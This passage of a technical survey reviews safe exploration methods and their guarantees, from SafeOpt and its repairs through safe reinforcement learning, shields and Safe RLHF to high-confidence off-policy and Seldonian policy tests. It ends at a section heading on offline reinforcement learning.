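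In *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) mention further uses of SafeOpt and its variants, including automating deep brain stimulation and tuning a particle accelerator. Their main concern was the software that such projects ran.

### The algorithm that people actually ran

As far as Fiedler and colleagues knew, every implementation of SafeOpt and its variants had replaced the proved β with a rule of thumb, such as setting it to 2, 3 or 4. The original paper does not report its exact settings, but Fiedler and colleagues inferred from its description that it did the same. Teams did this because the proved values are often so large that the algorithm cannot explore at all. But the theorem holds only for a valid β, so none of these implementations had the guarantee SafeOpt is known for.

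Choosing β by trial and error does not help either, because the user would have to let some tests fail to find a good value. SafeOpt was designed for settings where even the first unsafe test is unacceptable, and it relies on β to prevent that test.

To find out whether this matters in practice, Fiedler and colleagues generated 100 random functions, each with a norm of 10. They first tested the confidence bounds alone on 10,000 simulated data sets per function. With β = 2, the true function left the bounds somewhere in 27% of cases on average, though the figure varied greatly between functions. A failed bound does not always lead to an unsafe test, because the error may be in a harmless direction or far from the threshold. They therefore also ran the complete algorithm 10,000 times on each of 100 functions, with 20 tests per run. The table gives the results. "Final performance" is how far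 the value at the recommended setting is above the threshold, as a percentage of the distance from the threshold to the best possible value.

| Version | Runs that never started | Unsafe runs, average | Unsafe runs, worst function | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt with β = 2 | 1.93% | 3.95% | 28.62% | 88.75% |
| Valid formula, $B$ = 2.5 (too low) | 3.16% | 0.859% | 13.38% | 88.76% |
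| Valid formula, $B$ = 10 (correct) | 30.40% | 0% | 0% | 82.45% |
| Valid formula, $B$ = 20 (too high) | 68.34% | 0% | 0% | 76.69% |
| LoSBO | 0.018% | 0% | 0% | 90.90% |

The column for the worst function is the most important, because the theorem is supposed to hold for every function that meets its assumptions, and an engineer has only one machine, which may well be the worst case. With $B$ = 2.5, the average share of unsafe runs is below the 1% that the team set as δ, but the share on one function is 13%.

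The row with the correct $B$ shows why people turned to a rule of thumb. The theorem allowed unsafe tests in 1% of runs, but there were none in a million. The method was far more cautious than the 1% limit required, and as a result 30% of runs never got started.

Fiedler and colleagues accept that β = 2 can still be a useful heuristic. If a crash only wastes an afternoon, a few crashes may be acceptable in exchange for faster progress. For that situation, they recommend other methods that allow for some crashes and learn from them.

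### Using a valid width factor

The rows with a valid formula come from Real-β-SafeOpt, Fiedler and colleagues' name for the original algorithm with a modern bound. The bound replaces the worst-case quantity $\gamma_t$ with one that the computer can calculate from the tests so far. The theorem then applies again, but only if the user knows $B$.

Nobody seems to know how to find $B$ for a real machine. Fiedler and colleagues went through the known mathematical descriptions of the norm and found none that turns ordinary engineering knowledge into a number. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) concluded in a shorter paper for control engineers, *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, that reliably bounding the norm in this way is "at present" impossible. Guessing high doesn't solve the problem. Doubling $B$ from 10 to 20 more than doubled the share of runs that never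 started, and a user without some feel for the norm can't tell which guesses are high. The kernel also has to be right. When the team gave the algorithm a kernel that was much too smooth for the function, unsafe tests reappeared even though $B$ matched the function's norm.

### Relying on the rate limit alone

The second repair, LoSBO (Lipschitz-only Safe Bayesian Optimization), takes the Gaussian process out of the safety decision. It needs the rate limit $L$ and a firm limit $E$ on the size of the noise. After a test at $x$ with the result $y$, another setting $x'$ counts as safe if

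$$y - E - L\,d(x,x') \ge h$$

The proof is that the true value at $x$ is at least $y-E$, and between $x$ and $x'$ it can fall by at most $L$ times the distance. Suppose a test of the machine with the dial gives a score of 70 and the noise never exceeds 3 points. The true score is then at least 67, which leaves 17 points to spare, so the algorithm can move up to 1.7 units, or 1.6 when rounded down to a setting on this dial. If the limits $E$ and $L$ are correct, every test is safe, so the guarantee needs no δ. The algorithm still uses the Gaussian process to choose which safe setting to test next, so β affects only how quickly it learns, and users can adjust β freely.

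LoSBO had no unsafe runs in the comparison and the best final performance. However, the comparison favored LoSBO because the team computed the rate limit from the test functions and added 10%, so LoSBO always had a correct and fairly tight value. On a real machine, estimating the rate limit requires tests, which would have to be safe before the limit is known. Fiedler and colleagues argue that engineers can often derive a limit from physics or a detailed simulation, which is at least a more familiar task than bounding an abstract norm. The theorem also doesn't cover how well LoSBO explores. Fiedler and colleagues suspect that it fails to explore in some unusual cases, though they did not find one.

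LoSBO and SafeOpt both work through a grid of settings, which becomes impractical with more than about three dials. With 100 positions per dial, three dials give a million combinations and four give 100 million. LoS-GP-UCB, a variant by Fiedler and colleagues, searches the safe region directly instead of listing every point in it and keeps the same safety guarantee.

### Estimating the norm from data

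Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, object that the rate limit and the noise limit are usually unknown too, and that the rate limit is about as hard to estimate as the norm. They estimate the norm instead. In each round, their algorithm generates 1,000 random functions that agree with the measurements so far, apart from noise, and computes the norm of each. It discards as many of the highest values as a statistical theorem allows and uses the highest remaining one as $B$. A neural network can raise the estimate as an extra precaution, but the proof does not depend on it. Tokmak, Schön and Baumann (2024) described an earlier version in *PACSBO*, with a guarantee for the estimate of the norm but none for the safety of the whole algorithm. The 2025 paper adds the safety guarantee.

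The estimate was too low for two of the 200 artificial functions used to check it. The team also tuned the controller of a real pendulum over 30 rounds, and every experiment was safe. The algorithm repeats its calculations in small regions around each tested setting, which lets it use a finer grid. In simulation, it improved controllers with up to eight parameters.

The guarantee is weaker than those results suggest. The experiments' settings allow a 10% chance that the estimate of the norm is too low and a 1% chance that the confidence bounds fail. Multiplying 0.9 by 0.99 gives an 89% probability that every test is safe, and even that figure holds only with 99% confidence. A user could choose a stronger guarantee, but this requires a larger $B$ and slows exploration.

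The guarantee also assumes that the norm of the real function behaves like one more draw from the same distribution as the norms of the random functions. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that in practice nobody has access to the process that generates such functions in nature, so the choice of random functions amounts to prior knowledge about $f$. Instead of guessing a number, the user must trust a way of generating functions, and it is hard to say which is easier to get right.

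Learning a function's roughness from safe tests is also difficult because, as Tokmak and colleagues point out, functions tend to be roughest in unsafe regions. They give the example of a system that multiplies its distance from the target by a constant $a$ at every step. It slowly settles down when $a$ = 0.9999 but drifts away exponentially when $a$ = 1.0001. They take this as a reason to estimate the norm only in small regions around the tested settings, since the algorithm should not test unsafe ones. That is sensible for settings well inside the safe set. But at the edge, where mistakes cause accidents, the algorithm has to judge untried settings using data from smoother regions.

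### The state of the problem in 2026

None of these repairs gives the user a number that is certain to be valid, and the disputed assumption was still in use in 2026. *Safe Exploration for Nonlinear Processes Using Online Gaussian Process Learning* (Tonini, Rastegarpour and colleagues, 2026), from the engineering company ABB and the Swedish university KTH, presents a controller that explores while it runs an industrial process. The controller starts from an approximate model of the process, and a Gaussian process learns what the model leaves out. The formula for β still contains a bound $B$ on the norm. When the controller cannot find an action that satisfies its safety condition, it may relax the condition at a penalty, but the theorem covers only the case where no relaxation is needed.

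Tonini and colleagues tested the controller only in simulation. On one benchmark, they also checked intervals that should have contained the true function 95% of the time. The intervals contained it about 34% of the time with one common family of kernels and 74.5% of the time with another. The researchers propose widening the intervals until they cover 95% of a separate set of measurements. This correction is reasonable where such measurements exist, but if a machine has never left its safe settings, there are none for the settings beyond them.

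## Safe exploration in reinforcement learning

SafeOpt can test any setting it has classified as safe, in any order, because returning to an earlier setting restores the machine. In reinforcement learning, an action also changes the situation in which the learner acts next. A Mars rover has to drive to a rock to examine it, and may then be unable to drive back. Such a learner has to avoid both dangerous places and places from which it cannot return.

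### Keeping a way back

*Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) defines exploration as safe if the agent can get back. Skiers, for example, are careful not to go down into a valley that has no lift. Most exploration algorithms of the time assumed there were no such traps, but most physical systems would break long before such an algorithm finished exploring.

Their learner starts with a belief, which is a probability distribution over the ways the environment might work. It has a home state, and someone may recall it at a random time $T$. A policy for exploring is safe if some return policy satisfies

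$$\Pr(\text{the return policy reaches home from } S_T) \ge 1-\delta$$

where $S_T$ is the state in which the recall finds the learner. It is not enough that a way back exists. Suppose a rover knows that one of two tracks leads out of a valley and the other ends in a pit, but not which is which. There is certainly a way back, yet driving into the valley is a gamble.

Moldovan and Abbeel proved that deciding whether a safe policy exists is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. They therefore used a stricter test that runs quickly. It replaces all the possible worlds with one average world and subtracts a penalty for every step with an uncertain outcome.

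Suppose a rover's only way back from a ledge crosses an unseen square, which has a 20% chance of being too high to climb. The true risk of getting stuck is 20%. In the average world, however, each attempt to cross succeeds with probability 0.8, so a rover that keeps trying always gets home. An algorithm that plans with averages alone would therefore calculate the risk as zero. The stricter test adds a penalty of $2p(1-p)$ per attempt, where $p$ is the probability that the attempt succeeds. Here the penalty is 0.32 and the rover needs 1.25 attempts on average, so the test puts the risk at 0.40, twice the true figure.

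The largest demonstration simulated a rover on a map of Mars, 2 kilometers by 1, divided into 5,000 squares. The rover could go down slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only 5 degrees. An ordinary exploration method soon got stuck in a crater. Over 15,000 steps, the safe method gained more than twice as much information about the terrain as the ordinary method when the required return probability was 98%, and 11 times as much when it was 70%. Planning took about six seconds per step, compared with 1.6 for the ordinary method.

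The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the initial belief. The 98% also applies only to a single plan. The rover replans after every step, so the risk over a whole trip can be higher.

Later work applied the same idea under different assumptions. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) extends SafeOpt to a rover whose moves have predictable results, and gives a similar guarantee with less computation. In *Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics*, Brogat-Motte, Rudi and Bonalli (2025) study systems with random disturbances such as wind. Their method starts from one control known to be safe and one known to bring the system to a state from which someone can reset it. They point out that operators can often reset a batch chemical reactor only in the early phases, before irreversible reactions occur. They tested the method on a simulated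 two-dimensional system.

### Certifying a region of stability

In *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues (2017) defined safety through the region of attraction, a set of states that the system never leaves under a given policy and from which it eventually settles at its goal. They did so because staying under control is a more natural goal for a continuously moving machine than returning to an exact starting point.

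A Lyapunov function can certify a safe region. It gives each state a score that is zero at the goal and positive everywhere else. For a mechanical system, energy often works as the score. If a region contains all states with scores up to some level, and every step from those states lowers the score, the system must stay in the region and approach the goal.

The algorithm cannot predict the result of a step exactly, so it checks the worst plausible case. Suppose a car is 1 meter from the center of its lane, and the model predicts that the next step will bring it to 0.8 meters, give or take 0.1. Even in the worst case, the car gets closer to the center. At 2 meters, the model predicts 1.6, give or take 0.5. The car might end up at 2.1 meters, so the algorithm cannot certify the 2-meter position yet. Measurements taken closer to the center may reduce the uncertainty from 0.5 to 0.3, and the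 algorithm can then extend the certified region to 2 meters if every position in between also passes.

Berkenkamp and colleagues proved that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the certified region always lies inside the true one and no experiment drives the system out of it. After enough measurements, the algorithm also certifies nearly the largest region possible with the given Lyapunov function. The proof assumes a starting policy that works close to the goal, known limits on how sharply the system and the policy respond to changes, and a valid width factor β, as in SafeOpt.

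Berkenkamp and colleagues demonstrated the method on a simulated pendulum that a small neural network had to balance upright. The initial model of the pendulum had the wrong mass and no friction. After 50 measurements the certified region had grown well beyond its initial size, and the pendulum never fell. But they had set β to 2, as SafeOpt's users did, so the stated probability applied to each state separately, not to the whole region.

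Like SafeOpt, the method works through a grid, which limits it to systems with few variables. A pendulum has two variables, its angle and speed, while a robot arm with six joints has twelve.

### Limits on average cost

Researchers who wanted to train large neural networks mostly settled for a weaker promise. They used the constrained Markov decision process, a reinforcement learning problem in which actions have costs as well as rewards, and in which the average total cost must stay under a limit $d$:

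$$J_C(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t c_t\right] \le d$$

Here $c_t$ is the cost at step $t$ under the policy $\pi$, and the discount factor $\gamma$, slightly below 1, gives later costs less weight. This constraint no longer guarantees that the agent can return from every state it enters. A policy can satisfy a limit of 1 with a cost of 0 in 99 out of 100 runs and a cost of 100 in the other. It may even lead the agent into a trap, if it does so rarely enough.

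The usual way to enforce the limit is a Lagrange multiplier, which turns it into an adjustable penalty. The learner maximizes its reward minus λ times its cost, and after each round of training the multiplier λ changes according to

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\bigl(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(J_C(\pi)-d)\bigr)$$

where $\eta$ sets the speed of adjustment. Suppose the limit is 10, $\eta$ is 0.01 and the current policy costs 60. The multiplier then rises by 0.5 per round. After four such rounds it is 2, and the learner will give up two points of reward to avoid one point of cost. Once the cost drops below 10, the multiplier shrinks again. The learner breaks the limit for as long as the multiplier takes to catch up, so at best the guarantee applies to the final policy.

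### Constrained Policy Optimization

Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, tried to restore a guarantee for every policy produced during training. They proved that two policies with similar action probabilities have similar average costs. A learner that starts within the cost limit can therefore stay within it by subtracting from the limit a safety margin that grows with the size of each policy change. In practice, this margin forces the learner to take very small steps.

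Their algorithm, CPO, drops the margin and instead caps the size of each step. It measures the step by the KL divergence, which is the average log-ratio between the probabilities that the new and old policies give to the same actions. If the cap is $\kappa$, the new policy's cost is at most

$$d + \frac{\sqrt{2\kappa}\,\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

where $\epsilon$ is the most that following the new policy for one step can change the expected future cost in any state. With the common choices γ = 0.99 and $\kappa$ = 0.01, the second term is 1,400 times $\epsilon$. If each step costs either 0 or 1, the total discounted cost can never exceed 100 anyway. The bound then tells the user something only if $\epsilon$ is below about 0.07.

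The algorithm that Achiam and colleagues ran departs further from the theorem. It uses a linear approximation of the constraint, estimated from samples, so it can exceed the limit. When it does, it takes a recovery step solely to reduce the constrained quantity.

CPO still worked fairly well on simulated robots, including a four-legged one and a simple humanoid. In one task, the robots earned rewards for running in a wide circle but had to stay inside a narrower safe area. CPO kept the cost close to the limit, while the multiplier method often corrected too much or too little. Fixed penalties did even worse. With a penalty of 1, the four-legged robot ran up very high costs, and with a penalty of 5 it never learned to earn any reward.

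In 2019 Achiam and others at OpenAI released Safety Gym, a collection of simulated tasks in which robots have to reach goals while avoiding hazards. Their comparison of algorithms reversed the earlier ranking. The plain multiplier kept to the limits more reliably than CPO, which was hampered by approximation errors. The multiplier is also much easier to program, so there was little reason to prefer CPO, even though its theorem was stronger.

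### Safe RLHF and language models

Researchers then applied the multiplier to language models, which developers commonly train by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare a model's responses, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the first model learns to produce responses that the second one scores highly. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) asked people to judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately. They used these judgments to train a reward model for helpfulness and a cost model that gives harmful responses a positive score and harmless ones a negative score.

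Dai and colleagues originally wanted every response to have a cost of zero or less. Reinforcement learning cannot easily ensure this for everything a model might write, so they limited the average cost instead. Nine responses with a cost of −2 can then offset one with a cost of 15, just as good rounds offset bad ones under a conservative bandit. They could tighten the limit by adding a constant to the average, but no constant would make it apply to each response.

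"Safe RLHF" trained Alpaca-7B, a small open model, in three rounds. On the paper's evaluation prompts, the share of responses that human raters judged harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, and raters also found the model considerably more helpful. According to GPT-4's ratings, the adjustable penalty on harmful responses balanced helpfulness and harmlessness better than any of the seven fixed penalties tested. Some of the improvement across the rounds probably came from changes to the training set, because from the second round on the team also sought out and added prompts that made the model misbehave.

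Safe RLHF has no theorem about the trained model's behavior. Its limit applies to the scores of a cost model, which correctly separated safe from harmful responses in about 96% of cases in the first round and about 85% in the later ones. A follow-up, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025), notes that the method "lacks formal guarantees" that the trained model meets its constraint.

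Theorists have since started to fill the gap. *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives two multiplier algorithms that provably converge, and bounds the number of human comparisons they need. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) sets a stricter standard, roughly the one promised for robots with CPO in 2017. It requires every policy run during training, even one used only to collect feedback, to meet all the harmlessness limits with high probability.

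### Shields

Another group of researchers checked the learner's actions instead of changing the learner. They used a filter, called a shield, between the learner and its environment. The shield lets safe actions through and replaces unsafe ones, so the proof has to cover only the shield, which can be much simpler than the learner.

A robot moves north, south, east or west on a grid of nine squares. The numbers are the squares' heights. The robot can drop any distance but can climb only one level at a time.

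| | West | Middle | East |
|---|---|---|---|
| **North** | 3 (home) | 3 | 3 |
| **Center** | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| **South** | 1 | 3 | 2 |

The shield works backward from home. It first marks every square from which the robot can step directly to home, then every square from which it can step to a marked square, and repeats this until there are no more squares to mark. This marks seven squares. The two low squares in the west remain unmarked, because a robot there can move back and forth between them but never climb out. The shield therefore blocks the three moves that lead into them.

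It does allow the robot to drop from the northeast corner to the square below, also a fall of two levels, because the robot can return through the southeast corner. A simple rule against steep drops would have blocked this move unnecessarily.

With the shield, the robot can learn by any method, or move at random, and will always be able to get home. But the proof assumes that the map is correct. If the southeast corner is really at height 3, the robot can't get home from the square above it, and the shield will still let the robot drop into that square.

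*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) describes how to build shields automatically from a safety specification in temporal logic, a formal language for rules about what must always or never happen. In its experiments, agents with a shield performed at least as well as those without one, and usually learned better. According to the paper, the method's main downside is that it needs an approximate model of which actions are unsafe, and when.

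Aerospace engineers call this arrangement runtime assurance. The US Air Force has flown an example on its F-16 fighters since 2014, and credits it with saving several pilots. The system continually compares the aircraft's predicted path with a terrain map. If a crash is imminent, it rolls the wings level and pulls up. It overrides the human pilot, who may have lost consciousness, and nobody had to prove anything about how pilots fly to build it. This is good evidence that runtime assurance works when the danger is easy to specify and one simple maneuver usually avoids it, but weaker evidence for tasks where nobody can specify the danger or design the maneuver.

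Yang, Zheng and Li (2026) write in *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* that hand-designed filters also tend to be too restrictive. A learner can enlarge its safe zone by improving its model, and a larger zone gives it more data for the model. Yang and colleagues proved that this works only if data from inside the zone carry information about what lies outside, which requires an assumption such as a limit on how sharply the environment can change. Extracting all the information in the data is another NP-hard problem, so their practical algorithm approximates it. The algorithm broke no constraints on a set of classic control tasks.

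### Backup controllers that learn the dynamics

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall, 2026) presents a shield that works without advance knowledge of the system's dynamics. It requires a simple backup controller and a region in which that controller keeps the system safe indefinitely. Before each action, the shield predicts what would happen if the learner took the action and the backup controller then took over. It allows the action if the system would very probably stay safe and return to the region within a set number of steps. Otherwise, the backup controller takes over immediately.

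If the shield allows a risk of 1 in 10,000 at each step, a run of 1,000 steps has at least a 90% chance of being safe. This assumes that the model's error bounds hold and that its predictions roughly follow a bell curve.

Goodall compared the shield with CPO and with a multiplier method, neither of which needs a backup controller. The table gives the average reward at the end of training, followed by the share of safe behavior.

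| Task | Shield | CPO | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move a cart while balancing a pole | 30.7, 100% | 152.0, 98.0% | 171.0, 81.1% |
| Steer around an obstacle (harder version) | 22.9, 100% | 15.3, 93.9% | 34.2, 0% |
| Drive within a speed limit | 23.0, 100% | 22.9, 97.4% | 22.9, 0% |
| Hop on one leg | 1,000, 100% | 1,005, 97.6% | 624, 0% |

The multiplier method did much worse than CPO here, the opposite of the Safety Gym result, so the ranking of the two methods depends on the tasks and the tuning. The shield had perfect scores, but its guarantee did not hold early in training, when the model was still inaccurate and the system broke its constraints.

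In the hopping task, the shield intervened at every step, so the learned policy never controlled the robot. The robot collected its 1,000 points for staying upright. Goodall attributes the constant intervention to the difficulty of verifying a large enough safe region for a robot that has 11 state variables and makes and breaks contact with the ground.

### Starting from a cautious policy

*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) uses a cautious policy from a simulator or stored data as the fallback. Its algorithm, SOOPER, adds the cost so far in each episode to a pessimistic forecast of what the cautious policy would still incur if it took over after the next action. If the budget is 10, the cost so far is 4, and later costs count in full, the learner may act when the forecast is 5, for a total of 9, but the cautious policy takes over when the forecast is 7,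 for a total of 11.

Wendl and colleagues proved that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the average cost stays within the budget in every episode and regret grows more slowly than the number of episodes. This restores the guarantee during training that was lost with the multiplier, but only for average cost. The proof requires both a cautious policy that is safe under every plausible model and the norm bound that SafeOpt's users could not determine. In their experiments, Wendl and colleagues replaced the Gaussian process with a group of neural networks and used the networks' disagreement to measure uncertainty.

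SOOPER satisfied its safety constraint on all five simulated tasks with changed dynamics, some of them from Safety Gym, while other methods violated theirs on some tasks. It also learned on a real remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal behind three tires. Over five repetitions, it roughly doubled the reward of the cautious policy and satisfied the constraint throughout. This is stronger evidence than most of the field has, since the learning took place on hardware. But each episode started with a reset, so the car did not have to return to the start by itself. Wendl and colleagues list learning without resets as an open problem.

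### The cost of computation

The return-path methods have stayed limited to small problems partly because of computing time. The time needed to update a Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of measurements, so twice as much data takes eight times as long. Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026), in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, replace the Gaussian process with a weighted average of nearby measurements. Each new measurement then changes only a few stored totals, so the time per update stays constant as data accumulates.

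Murali and colleagues tested the method on terrain data from the same area of Mars that Moldovan and Abbeel had used. Exploration took 0.79 seconds, compared with 10.73 seconds for a method based on Gaussian processes. The new method entered no unsafe squares, while the older one entered one, but the new method needs more measurements to expand its safe set. The map had 1,600 squares, less than a third of the number in the 2012 simulation. Murali and colleagues also assume that the rover knows exactly where each move will take it and how sharply the danger can change from one square to the next.

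## Statistical tests before a new policy is used

SafeOpt, shields and conservative bandits all let a learner experiment on the live system. A company can instead keep its baseline policy running and use the records to estimate how a new policy would have performed, which researchers call off-policy evaluation. The company can do this without first exposing anyone to the new policy, even the small group of users in an A/B test. Adding a lower confidence bound to the estimate gives the company a rule for deciding when to release the new policy.

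### Reweighting old records

Suppose a website has two advertisements, A and B. Its baseline policy picks at random, showing A to 80% of visitors and B to 20%. The company is considering a policy that reverses these shares. Of 100 recorded visitors, 80 saw A and 8 of them clicked, while 20 saw B and 6 of them clicked, so the baseline's click rate is 14%.

The new policy would show B four times as often and A a quarter as often. Importance weighting therefore counts each click on B as 4 and each click on A as 0.25. The weighted clicks total 26, so the new policy's estimated click rate is 26%.

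The estimate is correct on average but much less certain than an ordinary average. One record can now count for up to 4 instead of 1, so Hoeffding's inequality subtracts four times as much. With δ = 0.05 and 100 visitors, that is 0.49, which puts the lower bound below zero. With the same proportions, the company would need about 1,700 visitors to get a lower bound above 14%.

When a policy makes several decisions in a row, the records consist of trajectories, which are sequences of situations, actions and rewards. The weight of a trajectory is the product of the ratios for all its decisions:

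$$w = \prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

where $\pi(a_t\mid s_t)$ is the probability that a policy takes action $a_t$ in situation $s_t$.

The baseline's records contain no data on actions it never takes. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015) showed in *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* that the method therefore underestimates the value of a new policy that takes such actions, because it treats the missing trajectories as if they had earned the lowest possible reward. This is sensible when the effects of an untried action are unknown, but it means the method can only recommend policies built from actions the baseline sometimes takes.

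### Releasing a policy only if it passes

The same three researchers turned the bound into a learning algorithm in *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (2015). It works as follows:

1. It puts a fifth of the trajectories into a training set and the rest into a test set.
2. It searches the training set for the most promising policy that is also likely to pass the test.
3. It computes a lower bound on that policy's value from the test set.
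4. If the bound is at least as high as the baseline's performance, it returns the new policy. Otherwise it returns "no solution found", and the baseline stays in use.

The split is necessary because a search through thousands of policies will find some that did well on the training data by luck. Testing only one policy, on fresh data, keeps the chance of releasing a bad one at δ or less.

Thomas and colleagues tried three ways of computing the bound. The strict one holds for any distribution of rewards. The other two, Student's t-test and a resampling method called the bootstrap, rely on approximations and need less data. On Mountain Car, a standard simulated task in which a car with a weak engine has to get up a hill, the strict version found an improvement with 900 trajectories. The bootstrap needed as few as 50 in some experiments. With δ set to 5%, fewer than 0.6% of the policies that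 passed on Mountain Car were worse than the baseline, and none of those that passed on the other two tasks were worse.

The guarantee covers only one release. The paper originally gave a bound of 2δ on the chance of accepting a bad policy, however many rounds the algorithm ran. Thomas (2017), in *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015*, corrected this to $k\delta$ for $k$ rounds. At δ = 0.05, the corrected bound reaches 100% after 20 rounds, so a company that updates its policy daily has to choose a much smaller δ and collect more data for each test.

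### Why long sequences ruin the bound

Suppose a baseline chooses between two actions with equal probability, and a new policy picks one of them 60% of the time. This is a small change, but the largest possible weight grows by a factor of 1.2 with every decision. The table shows how many trajectories are needed for Hoeffding's inequality to give a bound within 0.1 of the estimate, with δ = 0.05 and total rewards between 0 and 1.

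| Decisions per trajectory | Largest possible weight | Trajectories needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 216 |
| 20 | 38 | 220,000 |
| 100 | 83 million | about $10^{18}$ |

Hoeffding's inequality overstates the uncertainty because it allows for enormous weights that almost never occur. In one test on Mountain Car with 20 decisions per trajectory, Thomas and colleagues calculated that a weighted reward could be as high as 2.5 billion, but the highest they observed in 100,000 trajectories was about 316. The inequality gave a lower bound of −5,831,000 for a quantity that must lie between 0 and 1.

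Their own inequality caps every weighted reward at a threshold, about 100 in this case. Capping can only lower the average, so a lower bound on the capped average is also a lower bound on the original one. The new bound was 0.154, compared with an estimate of 0.191.

This was a large improvement, but the method still needed a great deal of data on a more realistic problem. Thomas and colleagues used records from a large company's website to build a simulator of visitors who see up to 20 advertisements each. The new policy earned 0.086 clicks per visitor and the baseline 0.0765. It took 2 million trajectories to show with 95% confidence that the new policy was better, and even then the lower bound on its clicks per visitor was only 0.077. The website had hundreds of thousands of visitors a day, so it could collect that many trajectories within days, which a hospital could not do.

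*Off-Policy Interval Estimation with Lipschitz Value Iteration* (2020) found that the 2015 bound stayed close to zero at every sample size tested. Its own method gave much tighter bounds but requires assuming a limit on how sharply values change between similar situations. Without some such assumption, importance weighting can need exponentially more data as the number of decisions grows.

### Seldonian algorithms

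The 2015 algorithm protects only the reward, but a user may care more about something else, such as fairness or a dangerous side effect. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, published in *Science* in 2019, generalized the test. The user supplies a measure $g$ of undesirable behavior, for which values above zero are unacceptable, and the algorithm $a$ must satisfy

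$$\Pr\bigl(g(a(D)) \le 0\bigr) \ge 1-\delta$$

where $D$ is the data and $a(D)$ the solution the algorithm returns. When nothing passes, the answer is again "no solution found". The paper calls such algorithms Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* novels.

The education experiment predicted university grades from nine entrance exam scores, using data on 43,303 students in Brazil. Standard methods predicted grades that were too high for men and too low for women. UMass Amherst's *AI Safety*, a website by the same team, puts the gap at about 0.3 points on a four-point scale. The Seldonian versions kept the gap within 0.05 points with about 95% probability, but their predictions were slightly less accurate overall.

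In a second experiment, algorithms predicted whether a student's grade average would be above 3.0, under five definitions of fairness. The Seldonian algorithms kept their failure rate below 5% for all five, while two other methods designed for fairness each violated at least one definition. With little data, though, the Seldonian algorithms often returned no solution.

In the diabetes experiment, an algorithm adjusted a calculator that tells a person how much insulin to inject before a meal. The calculator has two settings that a doctor must tune for each patient. Too much insulin causes low blood sugar, which can be fatal, so the algorithm was not allowed to make low blood sugar more common than it was under the initial settings. Thomas and colleagues used a simulator that the US Food and Drug Administration accepts as a substitute for animal trials. In 200 trials, the algorithm never returned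 settings that broke this rule, and it found improvements with one to five months of data. A comparison algorithm that only penalized low blood sugar often made it more common.

A few months of data were enough partly because the researchers treated the choice of settings as one random decision per day. Each day then had a single ratio instead of a product over all the injections, which avoided the problem of long sequences. They also compared only a short list of candidates and used the t-test, because strict versions of these algorithms often need too much data. The researchers call the less strict versions "quasi-Seldonian", and their 95% confidence level is approximate. Even 200 trials without a failure are consistent with a true failure rate of 1.5%.

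Thomas and colleagues presented these experiments as proof of principle and warned against using the diabetes algorithm in clinics as it stood. The Seldonian Toolkit's *Example* now offers the same task as a software tutorial. The framework does not prevent bad behavior that the user did not anticipate, which is the kind that crashed SafeOpt's drone. Rare disasters are also hard to rule out with any test of this kind. Showing with 95% confidence that something happens less than once in 10,000 trials takes about 30,000 trials in which it never happens.

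### Keeping the baseline where data are thin

A test on the whole policy either accepts or rejects it. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017) proposed deciding separately, for each action in each situation, whether the new policy may depart from the baseline. The method, SPIBB, counts how often each action appears in the data for that situation. Where the count is below a threshold, it copies the baseline's probability for that action.

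Suppose the baseline takes action A 50% of the time, B 30% and C 20%, and the data contain 100 trials of A, 40 of B and 2 of C. With a threshold of 10 trials, SPIBB keeps C at 20% and gives the other 80% to whichever of A and B looks better. C stays at 20% even if both of its trials went very well.

Ordinary learning from stored data has no such protection. Laroche and colleagues tested it on a grid of 25 squares with four possible moves, using 100,000 generated data sets. On average it improved on the baseline, but it fairly often produced a catastrophic policy. This happened because the baseline took some actions so rarely that even large data sets contained only one or two trials of them, and the learner relied on lucky results. SPIBB was nearly always safe, even in the worst 1% of runs.

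The theorem guarantees that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the new policy is at most a margin ζ worse than the baseline. On this grid the baseline scores 0.4 and the best policy 0.6. With ζ = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the paper's formula requires a threshold of about 8 million trials for each action in each square. SPIBB would then copy the baseline everywhere unless it had an extremely large data set. In the experiments, SPIBB performed well with thresholds of about 5 to 20, which the theorem does not cover. SafeOpt likewise performed well with a width factor that its theorem does not cover.

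Laroche and colleagues also tried a variant that can reduce the probability of a rare action but not increase it. In the example, it could drop C altogether. This variant has no safety guarantee, but in most of their experiments it was safer and better than the original. One reason is that a baseline tends to choose good actions, so an action it rarely takes is probably worse than average.

### Offline reinforcement learning

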